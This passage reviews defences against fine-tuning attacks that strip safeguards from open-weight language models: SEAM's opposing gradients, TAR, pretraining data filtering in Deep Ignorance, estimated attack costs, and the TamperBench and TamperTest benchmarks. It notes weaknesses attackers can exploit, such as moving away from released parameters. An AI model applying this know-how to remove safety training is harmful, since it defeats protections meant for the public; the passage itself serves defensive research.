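Without simulating an attack, SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. This is the reverse of MLDG, which encourages gradients to agree. Learning harmful behaviour then damages the model's ordinary ability. SEAM has a similar weakness to TAR's, because training enforces the opposition only near the released parameters, and an attacker can move away from them.

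*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data instead of using either earlier approach. An attacker then has to teach the model that material from scratch, which requires suitable data. Filtering is better suited to keeping specialized knowledge out of a model than to preserving refusals, since a model can comply with many harmful requests using ordinary knowledge. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, whereas they can apply TAR to a finished model.

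The tests in *Deep Ignorance* ran to 10,000 fine-tuning steps. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that this many steps would cost about $200. At that price per step, the 500 steps in most of TAR's tests would cost about $10. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to remove a safeguard changes with model size, so it is unclear whether the cost of an attack would rise or fall relative to training costs as models get larger.

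Newer benchmarks may make the defences easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning run, so it would reveal a safeguard that holds for 500 steps and then fails.
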